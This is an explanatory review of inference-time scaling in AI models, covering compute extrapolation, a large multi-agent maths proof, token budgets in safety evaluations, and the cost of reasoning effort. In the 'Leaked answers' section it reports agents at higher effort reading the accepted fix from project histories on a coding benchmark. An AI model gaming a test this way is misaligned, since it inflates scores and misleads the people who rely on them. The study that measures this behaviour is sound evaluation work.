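*EdgeBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern across a wider range of work. Agents had 12 hours for each of its 134 tasks, and each model had three trials per task. On single tasks, some performance curves rose steadily, while others stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, or even fell. Averaged over many tasks, the curves formed a smooth S-curve in each of six task families.

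### Going beyond the compute used in training

A model's training may limit how much compute it can use well on one task. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, imagines a model whose chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens during RL training. If longer chains don't improve its performance, more inference compute only brings it up to the level it reached in training. If it keeps improving at a million or a billion tokens, Tillman calls this compute extrapolation.

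The precise definition has to deal with outliers, since one enormous training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Compute extrapolation is any improvement that the same method yields above N. Tillman describes it with two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves up to 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20.
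- The slope compares the gain above N with the gain that the earlier curve predicts. If a model scores 60% at N, and the curve predicts 70% at 10 times N but the model reaches only 65%, the slope there is 0.5.

Tillman thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way. He thinks developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's hacking results fit this timing, because older models levelled off early while those from November 2025 onwards kept improving. Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward.

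However, only the developers know how much compute their models used per task in training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model that does well at 50 million tokens is extrapolating from much shorter tasks or was trained on very long ones. If it was trained on very long tasks, each further step requires more training on longer tasks, but if it is extrapolating, anyone with enough money can get more out of the existing model. They could buy much more this way if the ceiling is 1,000 or more, which Tillman considers possible in many cases.

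### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI used a large amount of inference compute to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and the question carried a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, found by an internal system, along with a version written for the proof checker Lean.

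TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the scale as 10,000 agents and 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. In OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as OpenAI's, quotes at length, the company launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved. The agents had their solution on 5 September, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, disputes the credit.)

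The proof's cost is known only roughly. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), a summary of a newsletter report, says OpenAI estimated the compute at millions of dollars. If that means $1 million to $10 million, the cost would be $100 to $1,000 per agent. The agents also worked on the other open prize problems and a few more, so this proof alone may have cost less.

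The proof shows that a very large amount of inference compute can produce a major result, at least where a program can check every step. It is less clear how much of the result came from the compute, because OpenAI also used a new model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and one success at one budget doesn't show how results change with compute. A hundred agents might have been enough, or Astra might have succeeded with 100,000. The case may also involve compute extrapolation, since Tillman thinks a system could scale the number of agents, among other things, beyond its training, but again only OpenAI has the training details needed to tell.

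### Safety thresholds and cheap tests

Developers and governments use capability tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, has argued that safety thresholds should state the inference budget. The hacking results strongly support this. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, whether this model was classed as safe or dangerous could depend on the token budget used in the test.

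Deciding which budget to state is harder. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets indicate what people with few resources could do and high budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, so one number can't cover both. A limit in tokens also goes out of date as prices fall, because more people can afford to exceed it. A limit in dollars would stay relevant longer, but testers would have to repeat their work as prices changed. And no evaluator can spend millions of dollars on each dangerous task to find out what 10,000 agents could do.

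Testers would therefore like to predict results at large token budgets from runs at small ones, and AISI is developing methods for this. Early progress can be a poor guide, however. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with repeated independent attempts on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means winning odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, since the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the original set ten times out of eleven. Several agents improved faster than this at small budgets, but in the combined results every one had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets, so a forecast from their early progress would have been too high. For AISI's older and newer hacking models, the error could be in the opposite direction, because the differences between them are clearest at large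 budgets.

Jorgensen and colleagues had some success with the narrower aim of telling successive generations of models apart. They could do this with 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, whereas the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. But it was hard to predict from limited data and older models which new tasks the newer models would solve. Those are often the tasks that matter for a safety test, and evaluators still need the long runs to find them.

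## Where extra reasoning is wasted and what it costs

Users of a reasoning model usually have to choose an effort setting before they know how hard the task is, and they can't tell from a correct answer whether a lower setting would have done as well. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for a service whose value buyers can't judge even after receiving it. To measure that value, they ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort setting. The models answer in one go on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, and work as agents over many steps on Terminal-Bench and a 44-task sample of SWE-Bench Pro.

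Higher effort usually raised the overall score. GPT-5.6-luna, the cheapest OpenAI model in the study, went from 76% at low effort to 97% at extra-high on AIME, and from 49% to 71% on Terminal-Bench. But the stronger GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and only 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high, but failed eight it had solved.

Some of these losses are due to chance, because each agent task ran only once per setting. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at each of two settings, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore also looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with four runs per setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at extra-high, but across the models such reversals were about as common as chance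 would predict. So the study doesn't establish that extra reasoning makes a model worse at particular tasks, though it does show that paying for a higher setting doesn't guarantee success on the tasks a model solved at a lower one.

The evidence of waste is firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Costs typically rose less for the proprietary agents. GPT-5.6-sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from rereading the growing record of earlier steps, which the model processes on every call. The agent made 28 calls per task instead of 15. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. On the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna made about four times as many calls with no reasoning as at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

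### Leaked answers

Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. The standard version of SWE-Bench Pro lets the agent read each software project's history, which can include the accepted fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access. Extra-high effort had raised GPT-5.6-sol's score from 61% to 77% in the original version, but in the corrected version it scored 59% at both settings. There are 44 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 14 points. Some other models still gained from extra effort in the corrected version. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 55% at low effort to 73% at maximum. But at their highest setting, all eight models scored lower than in the original. When agents can find a test's answers, some of the improvement from extra compute may come from searching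 harder for them.

### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning setting and retrying at the highest only if the answer fails a check. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, this had a success rate of 89%, compared with 83% when always using the highest setting, and cost 17% less. The median saving across models was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA Diamond. But on Terminal-Bench, four of the eight models cost more this way because they failed so often at the lowest setting that many tasks needed a second attempt.

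The improvement in success is less impressive than it sounds, because Sun and colleagues reconstructed the method from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either attempt succeeded. The result could therefore never be worse than the highest setting alone. A fairer comparison gives every method a second attempt. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved 60% of tasks with two low-effort attempts, at an average cost of $1.69 per task. Starting low and escalating solved 77% for $3.80, nearly as many as two extra-high attempts, which solved 80% for $6.04.

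It also needs a reliable check, which few users have outside fields such as programming. Asking the model to choose its own effort setting from the task description did not consistently work better than assigning settings at random.

### The benefit depends on the model

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, November 2026) shows how much the value of extra effort can differ between models. Agents had to measure the thermal properties of a simulated material by designing experiments and fitting the results with a simulator. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator lacked some of the real physics. For each property, the agents had to report a range they were 95% sure contained the true value. The main test, which Weston and colleagues registered in advance, was whether Claude Opus 5.5 would improve at maximum effort.

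| Model | Ranges containing the truth, default effort | Cost per run | Ranges containing the truth, highest setting | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | $0.32 | 45% | $0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | $0.01 | 90% | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | $0.07 | 89% | $1.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | $0.14 | 93% | $2.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | $1.04 | 100% | $3.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | $1.56 | 98% | $5.55 |

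Opus's large improvement did not come from giving wider ranges. At maximum effort, it did 23 times better than at its default on a score that rewards narrow ranges and heavily penalises misses. One setting lower, it did about as well at half the cost. The older Sonnet 4.5 and two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) showed no detectable improvement on that score. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, already wrote about 70,000 tokens per run by default, nearly as many as Opus at maximum effort, but only 38% of its ranges contained the true value.

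Fable 5.2 did slightly worse on the same score at maximum effort and cost more than three times as much. The study's cap on input tokens may explain this, since 60 of its 66 runs reached it.

In *CaveBench*, another November benchmark (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), more effort helped one model and hurt another. Models saw seven images from inside a physical apparatus and were asked which six hidden operations had produced the changes. Raising effort from low to high increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The effect also varied by apparatus. Sol rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in transparent material, though each had only ten questions, so the fall amounts to two answers. Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may draw a model's attention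 to extra details in the images that it then misreads.

These results and the early plateau on HealthBench make it hard to defend a single rule for how much reasoning effort to use. Users need to test effort settings on their own tasks and retest them when they change models.

### Paying once or paying every time

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later use, but it pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord gives the example of the first reasoning models. RL raised their total training cost by something like 1%, while their best results could need 30 times as much inference compute.

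Ord writes that the costs of extra reasoning "can't be made up in volume". Suppose longer reasoning raises the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.30. After about 345 million queries, the developer has spent an extra $100 million. A $100 million training run would also have cost 29 cents per query by then. After ten times as many queries, the training cost falls to 2.9 cents per query, but the extra reasoning still costs 29 cents.

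Ord applied this concern to METR's time horizons in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He read costs from a METR chart and divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get a cost per hour of human work. At their most efficient points, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Costs were much higher near a model's limit. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

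Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they were, AI would be able to do the tasks on the horizon trend well before using it for them became economical. But the evidence has a serious weakness, as Ord pointed out, because METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1. The true costs could be several times lower.

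### Larger tasks or dearer work?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that the higher cost of longer tasks makes AI less competitive only if it rises relative to the cost of human labour. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models completing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably among the exceptions.

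Ord replied that this might be a useful distinction but doubted that Greenblatt had drawn it in the right place. In METR's data, both the most efficient point and the point where gains run out seemed to become more expensive per hour. Newer models weren't always cheaper for the same work, since o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. But Ord accepted that METR's curves show what an agent had achieved when its budget ran out, not the best result possible at each price. An agent that had planned for a small budget might have done better.

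Neither side has the data to settle this. Greenblatt's charts use invented, illustrative numbers, and Ord's figures cover a few models from 2025 or earlier. AISI's results, in which tokens per hour of human work nearly tripled, come from giving the same models a larger budget, so they are weak evidence of how costs change between generations. Measuring that change would require the actual cost of running successive models on the same tasks, with instructions to economise. Even if Greenblatt is right, users still have to pay more for a longer task before they know whether the model has succeeded.

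### How quickly the price falls

Epoch AI accepts that long reasoning is expensive at first but doubts that it stays so. Developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better software and chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath; by December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to roughly fivefold a year.

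Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for a given level of benchmark performance, but also cites other researchers' estimates, which range from about 3 to 1,000 per year depending on the test and method. An older Epoch AI estimate of 9 to 900 per year is a poor guide here because it didn't account for reasoning models.

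If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a thirtyfold increase in cost would disappear in about one and a half to two years. Ord's barrier would then be temporary, and Ord also expected that users would have to wait for prices to come down. But Epoch AI acknowledges that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so the price of equally dependable work may fall more slowly. The estimate also applies only to a fixed level of capability. A company that always wants the best available model would face high prices again at each new level.

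### Training on the results of long reasoning

Developers might also shift the cost of long reasoning from running a model back to training one. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification, in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model.

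Training a network to predict the results of its own search has worked very well in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, which made its play much stronger than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated this after every 25,000 games. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, which is professional level, and 5,185 with it. The network had therefore learned much of what the search had found, but extra inference still added more than 2,000 points.

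Language models may be harder to improve this way because open-ended questions lack a clear result like a win in Go, so a model trained on long reasoning about them may also learn the mistakes in that reasoning. Ord adds that progress might stop after a few rounds, or that each round might need a larger model. In October 2025 Ord knew of no lab that had made the full cycle work for language models. The common practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning is only a partial substitute. The smaller model uses less compute per token, but it still has to write the long chain of thought.

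Results from Weston and colleagues suggest that newer models may need less reasoning for the same quality. At low effort, Fable 5.2 wrote about 2,800 tokens per run and 80% of its ranges contained the true value, against 62% for Opus 5.5 with 3,500 tokens. Fable still needed about 21,000 tokens to reach 99%. It also cost more per run than Opus at low effort ($0.24 against $0.14). Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether training on long reasoning produced the improvement.

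### Prices and capacity in late 2026

Those runs also give a rough idea of current token prices. Output made up about 70% of Fable 5.2's bill at default effort, or about $1.09 for 21,000 tokens, which is around $50 per million. Haiku 5.5 wrote about 96,000 tokens at maximum effort and its whole bill was $0.09, so its output price can't be much above $1 per million. These are prices on Amazon's cloud service, which are about 10% higher than the developers' own. Dollar comparisons between companies are less reliable because they charge differently for rereading earlier parts of a conversation. About 80% of Astra's bill was for storing the conversation for reuse, which OpenAI's own service doesn't charge for.

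A frontier agent's run on these measurement tasks therefore costs between one and six dollars. The user's time can cost more than the run. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, which raised the cost of GPT-5.6-sol's $1.24 programming task to $4.62. This assumes the user does nothing else while the model writes, so the added cost is better read as an upper estimate.

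The supply of inference compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general. If every task needed 30 times as much inference and nothing else changed, agent capacity would need a little over two years of 4.6-fold annual growth to serve as many tasks as before. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, though that figure doesn't separate out spending on serving users. The same report says Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

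### Who can afford the largest budgets

When progress came mainly from larger training runs, most customers used much the same models. Inference scaling lets customers with more money buy better results from the same model. Ord pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the most compute-intensive versions of its models.

Heavy use of inference also limits how many people can use a new capability at once. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks the first systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more than the people, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study the systems before they spread. But high running costs offer little protection against someone who needs only a few answers. A group seeking help with a biological weapon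 could spend its whole budget on a handful of questions.

The gap varies by task. On the thermal measurements, nine cents' worth of Haiku 5.5 came close to the reliability of a default Astra run costing over a dollar. A small budget can achieve a lot where a cheap model makes good use of extra reasoning. The gap is much wider for work like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which cost an estimated sum in the millions of dollars. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a result that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 to $40,000 in two years. Many users can wait that long, but not someone defending a computer network against an attacker who can pay now.

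AI developers have an advantage over even their richest customers, since they can run models they haven't released and don't pay the retail price. Ord warns that if developers use this inference compute to train better models, their best systems could become substantially more capable without outsiders knowing.
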